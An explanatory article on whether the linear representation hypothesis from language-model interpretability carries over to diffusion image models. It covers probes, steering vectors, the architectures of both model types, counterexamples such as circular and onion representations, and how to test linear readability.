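# What diffusion models show about whether linear representations are universal

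## How language models and diffusion models work, and what a linear representation is

Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers inside a neural network represent. In language models, the networks behind chatbots, much of this research assumes that the network encodes a concept, such as a sentiment or a grammatical gender, as a direction in the space of those numbers. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that used the term by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. Most of the evidence they review comes from language models, and they warn that support for the hypothesis in one model does not guarantee support in another with different training data or a different architecture. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise,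 differ from language models in training data, architecture and training loss, so they are a good test of whether the hypothesis holds beyond language models.

### Activations, directions and subspaces

At each layer, a network computes an activation for each position in its input. An activation is a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic.

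Suppose a network that processes photographs of faces produces the activation h = (2, 1, 0.5) for one photograph and g = (−1, 0.5, 3) for another, and the direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) corresponds to "smiling". Only the orientation of a direction matters, so researchers usually scale it to length 1. The dot product of two vectors multiplies them number by number and adds up the results. For the first photograph, v · h = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 0.5 = 2. For the second, v · g = −0.6 + 0.4 + 0 = −0.2. If smiling faces always give more than 1 and other faces always give less, we can tell whether a face is smiling by checking whether its dot product with v is above 1. A linear probe is this rule with v and the threshold learned from labelled examples.

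Adding 3v to g gives (0.8, 2.9, 3), whose dot product with v is 2.8, or 3 more than before. Changing an activation this way during a run is called steering. Adding 3v always raises the reading, but whether a smile appears in the picture depends on what the later layers do with the altered vector. A successful probe therefore doesn't prove that steering will work.

One activation can represent several concepts. Suppose the direction for "wearing glasses" is w = (0, 0, 1). Since v · w = 0 (the two directions are orthogonal), adding 3v doesn't change the glasses reading. But if the direction for "old" is u = (0.8, 0.6, 0), then v · u = 0.96, and adding 3v raises the age reading by 2.88. An edit meant to add a smile could therefore also make the face look older.

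A subspace is the set of all vectors one can make by scaling and adding a few fixed vectors. The vectors v and w span a plane inside the three-dimensional space, while a single direction spans only a line. Some concepts seem to need more than a line. For example, Lee and colleagues list studies in which language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, which requires a plane.

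The hypothesis can fail, because activations can contain information about a concept without representing it as a direction. For example, faces with activations (3, 0, 0) and (−3, 0, 0) might both smile, while a face at (0, 0, 0) does not. No direction and threshold can separate the first two from the third, but a simple non-linear rule can, by checking whether the first number is far from zero.

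The best-known example of a linear representation comes from word vectors from 2013. Adding a fixed gender vector to the vector for "king" gives a vector close to the one for "queen", and adding roughly the same gender vector to "man" leads to "woman". The modern hypothesis extends this idea to activations in general. Its versions range from the claim that some concepts are directions to the claim that all of them are.

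### How a transformer language model works

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first looks up a vector for each token in a table. Many designs add a second vector that marks the token's position, as *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) sets out, while others bring position in later. The result is the starting value of the residual stream, the running sum that gives a transformer its characteristic shape. A transformer is a stack of blocks, and each block reads the current vector and adds to it:

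h_new = h_old + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, while the feed-forward part works on each position alone. Because blocks only add to the stream, its value at any depth is the starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier components. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) works through this decomposition and credits Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, with describing the stream as the channel through which all components communicate. Directions are a natural way to represent information in this design, because one block can add a vector to the stream and a later block can detect it with a dot product.

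After the last block, the model normalizes the vector and multiplies it by a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes this step as

p(next token) = softmax(W · normalized h)

Each token's score is thus the dot product of the final activation with that token's row of W. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. In this example, the loss is 0.41 if that was the first token and 2.41 if it was the third. Training lowers the loss over a very large body of text.

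### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model learns to remove random noise that a fixed procedure has added to real images. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes generation as running this procedure in reverse, from pure noise to data.

Call the clean image x_0, and let ε be an image of pure noise, with every value drawn independently from a bell curve. The noisy image at timestep t is

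x_t = √(a_t) · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · ε

where a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows. Take a single pixel with the value 0.8 and a noise draw of −0.5. At a_t = 0.9 the noisy pixel is 0.95 × 0.8 − 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.60, still close to the original. At a_t = 0.1 it is 0.32 × 0.8 − 0.95 × 0.5 = −0.22, and mostly noise.

*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) showed that this approach could produce high-quality images. Each training step picks a random image, a random timestep out of 1,000 and a random ε, and forms x_t. The network, or denoiser, receives x_t and t and outputs an estimate of the noise, ε_θ(x_t, t), where θ stands for its weights. Training adjusts these weights to reduce the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖². The same weights are used at every noise level. The full derivation multiplies the error at each timestep by its own factor, but the paper's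 simplified version drops these factors, which makes nearly clean images count for less in training. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, this simplification cut the FID (a distance between generated and real images, lower being better) from 13.51 to 3.17.

If a noisy pixel is equally likely to have come from a clean value of 0 or 1, the guess with the lowest expected squared error is 0.5, even if no clean image contains that value. For a whole image, the best guess is the average of all clean images compatible with the noisy one, each weighted by its probability given the noisy image. This average is called the posterior mean, and it is blurry when the noise is high.

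Guessing the noise and guessing the clean image come to the same thing, because rearranging the first formula converts one into the other:

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √(a_t)

*Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this map the posterior mean predictor. The conversion rescales errors. If the network guesses −0.4 instead of −0.5 for the noise in the pixel above, the estimate of the clean value is 0.77 at a_t = 0.9 and 0.5 at a_t = 0.1.

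To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise, moves to a slightly lower noise level and repeats. Ho and colleagues add a little fresh noise after each step except the last. Large features form first and details last. When Ho and colleagues generated several faces from the same very noisy intermediate image, the faces shared only large-scale features, but faces generated from a less noisy one differed only in fine detail.

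Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, took the randomness out of sampling without retraining the network. Their method, DDIM, estimates the clean image and then puts back the predicted noise in the smaller amount that the next level calls for:

x_(t−1) = √(a_(t−1)) · x̂_0 + √(1 − a_(t−1)) · ε_θ(x_t, t)

In DDIM, the starting noise determines the picture. Sampling with 20 to 100 steps gave quality comparable to 1,000 steps, and pictures made from the same starting noise shared most of their high-level features regardless of the number of steps.

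A deterministic path can also run in reverse, from a photograph to the noise that would regenerate it. Many editing experiments depend on this process, called DDIM inversion. The experimenter inverts a real photograph to some noise level, alters something there and denoises again. The inversion is approximate because each step needs the noise prediction for the next image, which has not been computed yet. As *DIA* (2025) explains, the method uses the prediction for the current image instead. Song and colleagues inverted and regenerated CIFAR-10 images, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The mean squared error was 0.014 with 10 steps, 0.0009 with 100 and 0.0001 with 1,000. An edited photograph should therefore be compared with its unedited reconstruction rather than the original file.

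Flux and Stable Diffusion 3, two newer and widely used image generators, mix image and noise along a straight line, x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · ε, with t running from 0 to 1. In *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the Stable Diffusion 3 paper, Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) train the network to predict the difference ε − x_0. They show that this loss equals noise prediction with different weights on the noise levels, so the posterior mean remains available. However, timesteps are not directly comparable between schedules. Halfway along the straight line, image and noise have equal weight, while at step 500 of 1,000 on the schedule of Ho and colleagues, the image has a weight of about 0.28 and the noise about 0.96. Two papers that report results "at the middle timestep" may therefore be describing images with very different amounts of noise.

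Nearly all large modern image generators work on compressed images instead of pixels, according to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026). A separate network first shrinks the image, for example from a 256 × 256 colour photograph to a 32 × 32 grid with four numbers per cell. Diffusion happens on that grid, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. In these models, x_0 is the compressed image.

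### How the prompt gets in

A text-to-image model uses a text encoder to turn the prompt into vectors. The encoder is a separately trained language or vision-language model whose weights usually stay frozen. According to *DiTailed* (2026), Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux combine CLIP and T5 encoders, while Qwen-Image uses a vision-language model.

The older route from these vectors into the denoiser is cross-attention, which *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) added to the U-Net. Each image position computes a query vector, each prompt token supplies a key vector and a value vector, and the position receives a mix of the values, weighted by how well its query matches each key:

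Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. Text influences the image here, but the prompt vectors themselves stay fixed. Esser and colleagues argue that this is not ideal and replace it with joint attention. They put text tokens and image tokens into one sequence, keep separate weights for the two kinds, and let every token attend to every other. The text vectors now change from block to block as the image takes shape. *TIDE* (2026) reports that most current leading models have adopted this design.

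Samplers usually strengthen the prompt's effect with classifier-free guidance. The denoiser runs with the prompt and again with an empty prompt, and the sampler takes

ε_guided = ε_empty + s · (ε_prompt − ε_empty)

with s above 1. This looks like steering, since it adds a scaled difference vector, but the addition happens in the output and the network recomputes the difference for every image and every step. That guidance works is therefore no evidence that a fixed direction inside the network encodes anything.

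### U-Nets, diffusion transformers and where to measure

Ho and colleagues' denoiser is a U-Net, a network that relies mainly on small filters sliding across the image. Its first half shrinks the image in stages to a small central layer, and its second half expands it again. Shortcuts carry activations at each size directly from the first half to the second. According to *oboro* (2025), most mainstream generators up to about 2023 were U-Nets, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. Many interpretability experiments use SDXL. Podell, English and colleagues (2023) report in *SDXL* that the model has a second text encoder and a U-Net three times larger than its predecessors'.

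The central layer is an obvious place to look for concepts. Its activations are known as h-space. Earlier work edited images by changing these activations, and *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) builds on that work. But h-space doesn't hold all the information about an image, because some of it bypasses the central layer through the shortcuts.

In *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, Peebles and Xie (2022) replaced the U-Net with a transformer, the diffusion transformer or DiT. DiT cuts the compressed image into patches and treats each one as a token. With 2 × 2 patches, a 32 × 32 grid gives 256 tokens. In their largest model, each token is a vector of 1,152 numbers and passes through 28 blocks of equal width, so there is no narrow middle. A final linear map turns each token into predicted noise for its patch. The timestep sets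 how much each block scales and shifts its activations, so a block computes a somewhat different function at each noise level.

The model reached an FID of 2.27 on a standard benchmark of 256 × 256 photographs, better than every earlier diffusion model. Peebles and Xie concluded that the U-Net's built-in assumptions about images are not crucial. This helps with the question of universality, because experimenters can now compare two quite different architectures that do the same job. Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image are all diffusion transformers.

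| Place | Language model | U-Net denoiser | Diffusion transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Token vectors | Noisy image | Noisy image patches |
| Interior | Residual stream, one vector per token | h-space, and layers at each larger size | Residual stream, one vector per patch |
| Prompt | Same stream as everything else | Text encoder output, cross-attention layers | Text encoder output and, with joint attention, a text stream beside the image stream |
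| Output | Token scores | Predicted noise or clean image | Predicted noise or clean image |

A result at one of these places is only weak evidence about the others. The noisy image, for instance, is an input, not an activation, although some researchers look for directions there too.

### Differences that could matter

The most discussed theoretical reason to expect directions depends on how language models are trained. The proofs that Lee and colleagues review derive linear structure from softmax over a vocabulary together with the next-token loss, and they apply only to the last layer. A denoiser has softmax inside its attention layers but none over a vocabulary, and its loss is a squared error. A DiT also ends in a linear map, but that map doesn't score discrete alternatives against each other. If diffusion models have directions too, then directions don't depend on such scoring. A rival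 conjecture, which Lee and colleagues call largely speculative, is that networks tend to represent information in whatever form is easiest to retrieve. This would predict directions in both kinds of model.

Park and colleagues point out that, unlike a class label, the noise a denoiser is trained to predict does not depend on the image. The denoiser has to learn what faces or dogs look like only because it cannot otherwise separate the noise from the image.

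Images are also continuous, while text is discrete. Language has pairs of words, such as "king" and "queen", that differ in one respect, which makes it easy to compute a candidate direction. A smile is harder to isolate because it comes in degrees, appears at a particular place in the picture, and changes the cheeks and eyes along with the mouth. A test for linear representation may therefore fail on images because the concept was poorly isolated, rather than because the model represents it non-linearly.

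A language model runs its network once for each new token, whereas a diffusion model may run its network 20 to 1,000 times to make one image, each time at a different noise level. Each activation in a diffusion model therefore has a noise level as well as a layer and a position. "The smile direction" could mean the same vector at every noise level or a different vector at each one, and the second is a much weaker claim.

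It is easy to overlook that some diffusion models use a language model to encode the prompt. If adding a vector to the encoded prompt makes a face in the image look older, the direction may come from that language model. In that case, the experiment has tested a language model again, not the diffusion model. Diffusion models that take no text avoid this problem, so experiments on them are more informative, even though their images are modest.

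### Two senses of "universal"

"Universal" can mean that every network, whatever its architecture or data, encodes concepts as directions, or that different networks learn the same concepts. Neither claim implies the other. Two networks could both encode concepts as directions even if only one has a direction for dog breeds. Two networks could also both learn the days of the week, but one might represent them along a line and the other around a circle.

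Chen and colleagues use "universal" in the first sense. They tested a U-Net and several other diffusion models, including transformers, on datasets from CIFAR-10 to a large web collection, and found two properties that they called universal across architectures and datasets. Over a range of noise levels, the posterior mean predictor behaves almost linearly around a given noisy image, and only a small share of the possible changes to that image have much effect on the prediction. Both properties describe the map from noisy image to clean estimate, so they don't establish whether an activation inside the network encodes "smiling" as a direction. Even if the map is nearly linear around each image, the same vector may affect the prediction differently from one image to the next.

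The two claims also need different evidence. An experimenter can test the first by running the same test separately in each network and comparing the outcomes. Testing the second requires matching concepts across networks. Their activations differ in length and their individual numbers have no shared meaning, so (0.6, 0.8, 0) in one network does not correspond to (0.6, 0.8, 0) in another. The experimenter therefore has to use shared inputs and check whether a direction in one network responds to the same images as a direction in the other. A language model and an image generator that takes no text have no inputs in common.

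## Stating the claim precisely, with the results from language models

The claim "concepts are directions" is too loose to test because it doesn't specify which concepts, network or layer. Lee and colleagues trace the current wording to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, which held that "neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space". A feature is any property of the input that a network might represent, including concepts such as "smiling" and properties without names.

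### All features or some

In 2024 Lewis Smith distinguished two readings of that sentence. On the strong reading, every feature a network uses is a direction, so one solid counterexample refutes it. On the weak reading, only some features are directions. Lee and colleagues find that most papers rely on the weak reading, which is almost impossible to refute. If a feature turns out not to be a direction, a defender can reply that it was never one of the "some". Positive results are also hard to combine. Two of the studies they compare report a gender direction, but one tested whether "king" can become "queen" and the other looked at bias in sentences about nurses.

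"Direction" is ambiguous too. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found features that need a plane. They call these features linear because each lies in a small subspace, but non-linear because that subspace isn't a line. These features refute the claim that every feature is a single direction, but not the looser claim that every feature has its own subspace.

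The theory paper *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation, which concerns how a network stores features, from linear accessibility, which concerns how they can be read. Suppose a network stores three features in a plane, with directions a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87) and c = (−0.5, −0.87), and adds up the directions of the features present. If only a is present, the dot product with b is −0.5, although the correct value is 0. No linear map can recover three independent values from two numbers. A non-linear rule that keeps only the largest dot product gets the right answer if each input contains just one feature.

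### Subspace, measurement and intervention

The best-known mathematical version comes from Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They found three different ideas in the literature:

- **Subspace:** pairs that differ only in the concept, such as king/queen and man/woman, all differ along the same direction.
- **Measurement:** a linear probe can read the concept.
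- **Intervention:** adding a fixed vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

For the last layer of a language model, they prove that the three are connected. Write λ(x) for the final activation on a text x, and γ(y) for the row of the output matrix that belongs to the word y. Softmax makes the log-odds between two words a dot product:

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

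If the subspace idea holds, the difference in brackets is a positive multiple of one vector, γ_gender, for every such pair. Measurement follows, because λ(x) · γ_gender gives the log-odds up to a scale factor. Intervention adds another vector, λ_gender, to λ(x). This vector must have a positive dot product with γ_gender, so that adding it favours "queen" over "king". Its dot product must be zero with the vector for any concept that can vary independently of gender, such as capitalization, so that the odds of "King" against "king" stay the same.

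The vector used to read a concept is therefore not generally the same as the vector used to change it. Suppose γ_gender = (0.6, 0.8) and γ_capital = (0.8, 0.6). Adding γ_gender would raise the capitalization reading by 0.96. Adding (−0.6, 0.8) would raise the gender reading by 0.28 without changing the capitalization reading. The probe γ_gender and the steering vector (−0.6, 0.8) are both correct, although their cosine of only 0.28 could be mistaken for evidence that one of them is wrong.

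A deeper problem with cosines is that the training loss doesn't determine them. If we double the first number in every γ and halve the first number in every λ, the dot products between the γs and λs stay the same, and so do the model's predictions. But the γ directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), which were orthogonal, become (2, 1) and (2, −1), with a cosine of 0.6. The loss depends only on the predictions, so it gives no reason to treat either cosine as the meaningful one.

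Park, Choe and Veitch respond by replacing the ordinary dot product with a causal inner product, in which concepts that can vary independently are orthogonal:

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ · Cov(γ)⁻¹ · b

Here Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. The formula assumes that, for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, the value of one such concept is nearly independent of the value of another. This is a simple choice among several inner products that meet the requirement. It converts a reading vector into a steering vector: λ_gender = Cov(γ)⁻¹ · γ_gender.

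They tested this on LLaMA-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, using 27 concepts. For all but one, the relation between a thing and its parts, word pairs lined up with the average direction of the other pairs much better than random pairs did. A French-to-Spanish direction computed from single words also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia text, while the gender direction did not. When they added the gender steering vector after "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word, and when they added the largest amount of the vector, "king" fell out of the top five.

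The orthogonality results are weaker evidence. The LessWrong post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that such geometry appears almost everywhere, even where it shouldn't. Lee and colleagues add that random vectors with thousands of entries are nearly orthogonal anyway. This objection doesn't undermine the alignment of word pairs, which was compared with that of random pairs.

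Single-word pairs are also a limited way to define concepts. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that "king" and "queen" differ in first letter and playing-card rank as well as gender, and that no pair of words captures truthfulness. They instead use the differences between activations on contrasting prompts. An image denoiser has no output vector for each word, so researchers also have to compare activations, for example on images with and without a smile.

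Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, extend the point about cosines to any layer. If a change of coordinates multiplies activations by a matrix A, a steering vector v becomes Av, but a probe w becomes A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of A. Although v and w have the same number of entries, comparing them requires an inner product that the hypothesis doesn't specify. They also show that cosines between the query vectors of an attention layer aren't properties of the model, because one can rescale queries and keys in opposite ways without changing any output. Denoisers use the same kind of attention, so this applies to them too.

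### A definition that can fail

Lee and colleagues conclude that asking whether the hypothesis is true makes sense only after specifying a model M, a location l inside it, a feature f and a distribution D of inputs. They also separate the claim that the feature becomes linearly readable at that location (formation) from the claim that the rest of the network relies on it (use). The literature often conflates the two.

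To specify a feature, one gives its correct value y_f(x) for every input x, a loss ℓ_f that measures how wrong a reading is, and a tolerance ε. The feature is linearly represented at l in M over D if there are a matrix W and a vector b such that

E_(x∼D) [ ℓ_f( W · emb(x) + b, y_f(x) ) ] ≤ ε

In words, some linear probe on the activation emb(x) has an average error of at most ε. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, ε = 0.1 means the probe must be at least 90% accurate.

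To define what it means for the model to use the representation, we also need to specify an intervention I_f. The model uses the representation if replacing emb(x) with I_f(emb(x)) changes the output the way a real change in the feature would. For a steering vector v, I_f(emb(x)) = emb(x) + v.

In a diffusion model, M might be a particular U-Net, f might be "smiling", and D might be a set of face photographs with noise added. The location has to include the noise level, because a claim about the central layer can be true at high noise and false at low noise.

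Under this definition, a feature that lies on a circle in a plane counts as linearly represented because W may have several rows, even though Lee and colleagues list circles among the counterexamples to the strong reading. Passing their test therefore doesn't show that one direction is enough. The result also depends on how much error the test tolerates. Lee and colleagues describe tests in which linear decoders predict attributes such as object size from the activations of image classifiers significantly better than chance, but a decoder can beat chance and still be wrong much of the time.

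### What supports the hypothesis in language models

Even the success of word-vector arithmetic, such as king − man + woman ≈ queen, depends on which analogies are tested. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one collection. According to Lee and colleagues, it solved fewer than 30% in BATS, a larger collection that covers more kinds of relation.

A model trained on the board game Othello showed that the choice of feature matters just as much. The model sees only lists of moves and learns to produce legal ones, so researchers tested whether it also tracks the board. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues found that a non-linear probe could read the board accurately but linear probes did poorly, which looked like a clear failure of the hypothesis. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence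 Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. Lee and colleagues report that linear probes were 62 to 75% accurate with the old labels and 99% accurate with the new ones.

Suppose the reading along some direction is +1 when a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. The reading for a black disc is then +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's turns, so no threshold can identify black discs. A non-linear probe can identify them by combining the reading with information about whose turn it is.

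Nanda and colleagues tested the new labels further by adding vectors along the new directions, which let them control the model's moves. Without such a test, relabeling would make the weak reading irrefutable, since one can always relabel a feature until it fits. A failed probe on a diffusion model deserves the same search for new labels and the same kind of test before anyone calls the concept non-linear.

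Training data also makes a difference. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied factual relations such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation they fitted a single map, o ≈ W · s + b, from the activation s for the subject at a middle layer to the final activation o from which the model names the object. They took W from the Jacobian, the matrix that gives the first-order change in o for a small change in s, averaged over eight examples. They used the fitted map to edit the subject's activation and counted how often the edits worked. For example, an edit might aim to make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar instead of the trumpet.

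The success rate correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and object appeared together in the training text. It passed 90% once the average pair had occurred together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. This held early in training as well as late. Models are also most accurate on frequent facts, but accuracy alone doesn't seem to explain linearity. OLMo-7B correctly answered 84% of questions about stars and their constellations, but edits to this relation worked only 44% of the time, and the average pair had occurred together about 21 times.

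These are correlations from three models, and Merullo and colleagues didn't vary the frequencies. They also tested maps between activations rather than single directions. Still, the result is a reason for caution when comparing different kinds of model. If a language model has a direction for some concept and an image generator doesn't, the concept may have been too rare in the image generator's training images.

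### Circles, spirals and onions

Engels and colleagues found the best-known counterexample, a circle of weekdays, in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, along with a circle of months. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. By that standard, the weekday circle was among their strongest candidates for a feature that needs two dimensions.

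To test whether models use the circle, researchers asked them 49 questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. The researchers then replaced the activation for the starting day with an average activation, and set only its position on the circle to that of a different day. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation for the other day. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 8 questions right, about what guessing would give, so being able to read a feature from a model's activations does not prove that the model can use it.

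If the days of the week lie on a circle, no fixed steering vector can move every day to the next. Suppose day k is at (cos(360°·k/7), sin(360°·k/7)), with Monday as k = 0. Moving from Monday to Tuesday then means adding (−0.38, 0.78). Adding the same vector to Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), gives (−1.28, 1.21), which is further from Friday than Thursday was. Moving every day forward requires a rotation, so some researchers now steer language models along curves.

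More recent evidence suggests that the circle may not be continuous. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found seven separate states with little meaningful between them. Mentioning a time of day moved the weekday activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as much. Moving an activation partway towards the next day also had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. A smooth curve through a few points doesn't show that the points between them represent anything in the network. The same caution applies to a smooth path between a neutral face and a smiling one.

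Numbers are another exception. Lee and colleagues cite work on GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3 that found a spiral in the representation of numbers used in two-digit addition. A spiral needs more than one direction because it combines steady movement along an axis with rotation around it.

All of these shapes still lie in small subspaces, but Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) describe a more radical exception in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. A recurrent network reads its input one token at a time and keeps everything it needs in a single vector, which it updates at each step. The researchers trained such networks to memorize up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them.

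A linear solution would reserve a separate subspace for each position in the sequence. The smallest networks did something else. They used the same directions for every position and marked the position by size, as in

h = 1 · (first symbol) + 0.1 · (second symbol) + 0.01 · (third symbol)

with made-up scale factors. The network reads off the largest component, outputs that symbol, receives it back as input, subtracts it and continues with the next. The paper calls this an onion representation. It saves space, because 30 symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, far more than the 64 numbers in one of the small networks.

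To tell the solutions apart, the experimenters changed symbols in the stored vector according to each hypothesis and checked whether the network repeated the altered sequence correctly:

| How the edit assumes the network stores symbols | 64 numbers | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| One subspace per pair of neighbouring symbols | 1% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
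| One size per position (onion) | 87% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The large networks have linear subspaces, but the onion edit also works on them. So a successful intervention is compatible with more than one account of how a network stores information.

Small networks that don't receive their own outputs as input learned linear subspaces instead, so the onion representations depend on how a network produces its output as well as on its size. Csordás and colleagues used a toy task and didn't test transformers, so their result isn't evidence that large generators encode concepts by vector magnitude. It does show that architecture can determine whether a feature is linear, even with the same task and training data. An image sampler also feeds its output back in, but only the image passes from one step to the next, so it has no stored vector to peel in this way.

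### Why softmax favours directions

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) propose an explanation for why language models represent concepts as directions. They assume that each next word expresses a set of two-valued concepts, such as royal or not and male or female. The preceding text determines some of these values and leaves the others open.

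Consider texts that leave gender open. If gender is independent of the other concepts, the odds of male against female are the same whether or not the next word is about royalty. A well-trained model then has

λ(x) · (γ(king) − γ(queen)) = λ(x) · (γ(man) − γ(woman))

for all these texts. The two differences must match in every direction that the activations for such texts span. This is the parallelogram familiar from word vectors, and it follows from the fact that softmax turns a ratio of probabilities into a difference of dot products.

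Independence is a strong assumption, so the paper adds an argument about training. When the text does determine the gender, one of the two words should have a probability near zero. Softmax can bring that probability closer to zero only by increasing the difference between the two words' dot products. In this part of the problem, gradient descent, the usual training method, acts like a classifier that separates male from female contexts by the widest possible margin. Only one direction does that, so the difference vectors for all the word pairs turn towards it.

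In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosines between the differences for a given concept were at least 0.97. In LLaMA-2, directions computed from sentences and their translations matched the corresponding word directions better than unrelated ones, but much less closely than in the simulations. In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) get a related result without assuming that each word reveals all its concepts. Under their conditions, the final activation is approximately a linear function of the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities given the text.

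Jiang and colleagues conclude that linear structure comes from learning the probabilities of words and does not depend on the architecture. However, their model consists only of one vector per context and one per word, joined by softmax. It has no intermediate layers, so the proof covers only the last layer. Theirs is the best-developed theory, but it doesn't explain most of the experimental evidence, because experiments find the clearest directions in earlier layers. Lee and colleagues cite work on sentiment and political perspective in which probes and steering do best in the middle layers, and a broader study in which layer 15 of 28 was best. They treat the mismatch as an open problem.

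The theory predicts very little about image denoisers, which have no softmax over a vocabulary. The final linear map of a diffusion transformer makes pixel-level quantities readable at the end of the network but gives no reason to expect a direction for "smiling". Jiang and colleagues expect their ideas to extend to other domains, and mention an earlier theory of linear structure in text-to-image diffusion models that relies on the score, a quantity proportional to the predicted noise, instead of softmax. Another kind of explanation starts from the data, which may vary in only a few ways around any given image.

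### The assumptions to test

"Linear" can refer to at least eight assumptions in the interpretability literature, and language models show that some can hold while others fail. For instance, the days of the week can be read from a model's activations and have a low-dimensional representation, but no single added vector moves all of them forward. Each assumption therefore needs its own test in a diffusion model.

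| Assumption | What it claims | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | A linear probe recovers the concept from activations it wasn't trained on | A non-linear probe does much better, even after a sensible change of labels |
| Steerable | Adding a fixed vector changes the concept in the output and little else | The output doesn't change, or unrelated features change with it |
| Straight | Points on the line between two activations give intermediate outputs | The midpoint gives a broken image, or one unlike either end |
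| Stable | One direction has the same effect across images (a property called homogeneity), prompts and noise levels | Each image or noise level needs its own direction |
| Low-dimensional | A few directions account for most of the variation that matters | The effect is spread over a large share of all possible directions |
| Sparsely decomposable | Each activation is close to a sum of a few meaningful directions from a large set | The sum leaves out much of what the network uses, or the directions have no clear meaning |
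| Localized | Particular layers or components carry the concept | Replacing those parts has no more effect than replacing others |
| Shared between models | A direction in one model has a counterpart in another that responds to the same inputs | Matches are no better than between unrelated directions |

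## Testing whether a concept can be read with a linear probe

The simplest test of the linear representation hypothesis is to train a linear probe and check whether it can recover a concept from held-out activations. Since a high score is easy to get and can be misleading, what it is compared with matters as much as the score itself.

### The procedure

For a diffusion model, the test has five steps:

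1. **Choose a layer and a noise level.** *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), for example, fits a separate linear classifier at every boundary between blocks and every noise level.
2. **Record activations.** The experimenter can save them while the model generates images, or add noise to existing images and run the denoiser once. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, run the sampler backwards from real videos instead, because random noise would take a video off the path that the sampler follows.
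3. **Label them.** Labels can come from people, from the settings of a 3D renderer, or from another network, whose mistakes then become part of the test.
4. **Fit a linear map** ŷ = W · h + b from the activation h to the label, using part of the data.
5. **Score it on the rest.** Images from the same scene or prompt should stay on the same side of the split. Otherwise the probe can do well by recognizing the scene.

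Some properties, such as depth, vary across the picture. For these, the experimenter applies the same W and b at every position, which produces a map instead of a single number.

### What to compare the score with

A probe with many weights can succeed by memorizing. Given 1,000 labelled activations of 1,280 numbers each, a linear map can usually fit any set of labels perfectly, even random ones. Researchers therefore train a second probe on shuffled labels and subtract its accuracy on new data from the first probe's. The difference is called selectivity. A probe that gets 90% right with real labels and 20% with shuffled ones has a selectivity of 0.7. *Inside the Loop* (2026), a study of transformers that follow steps through a permutation, counts a step as readable if its selectivity is at least 0.5.

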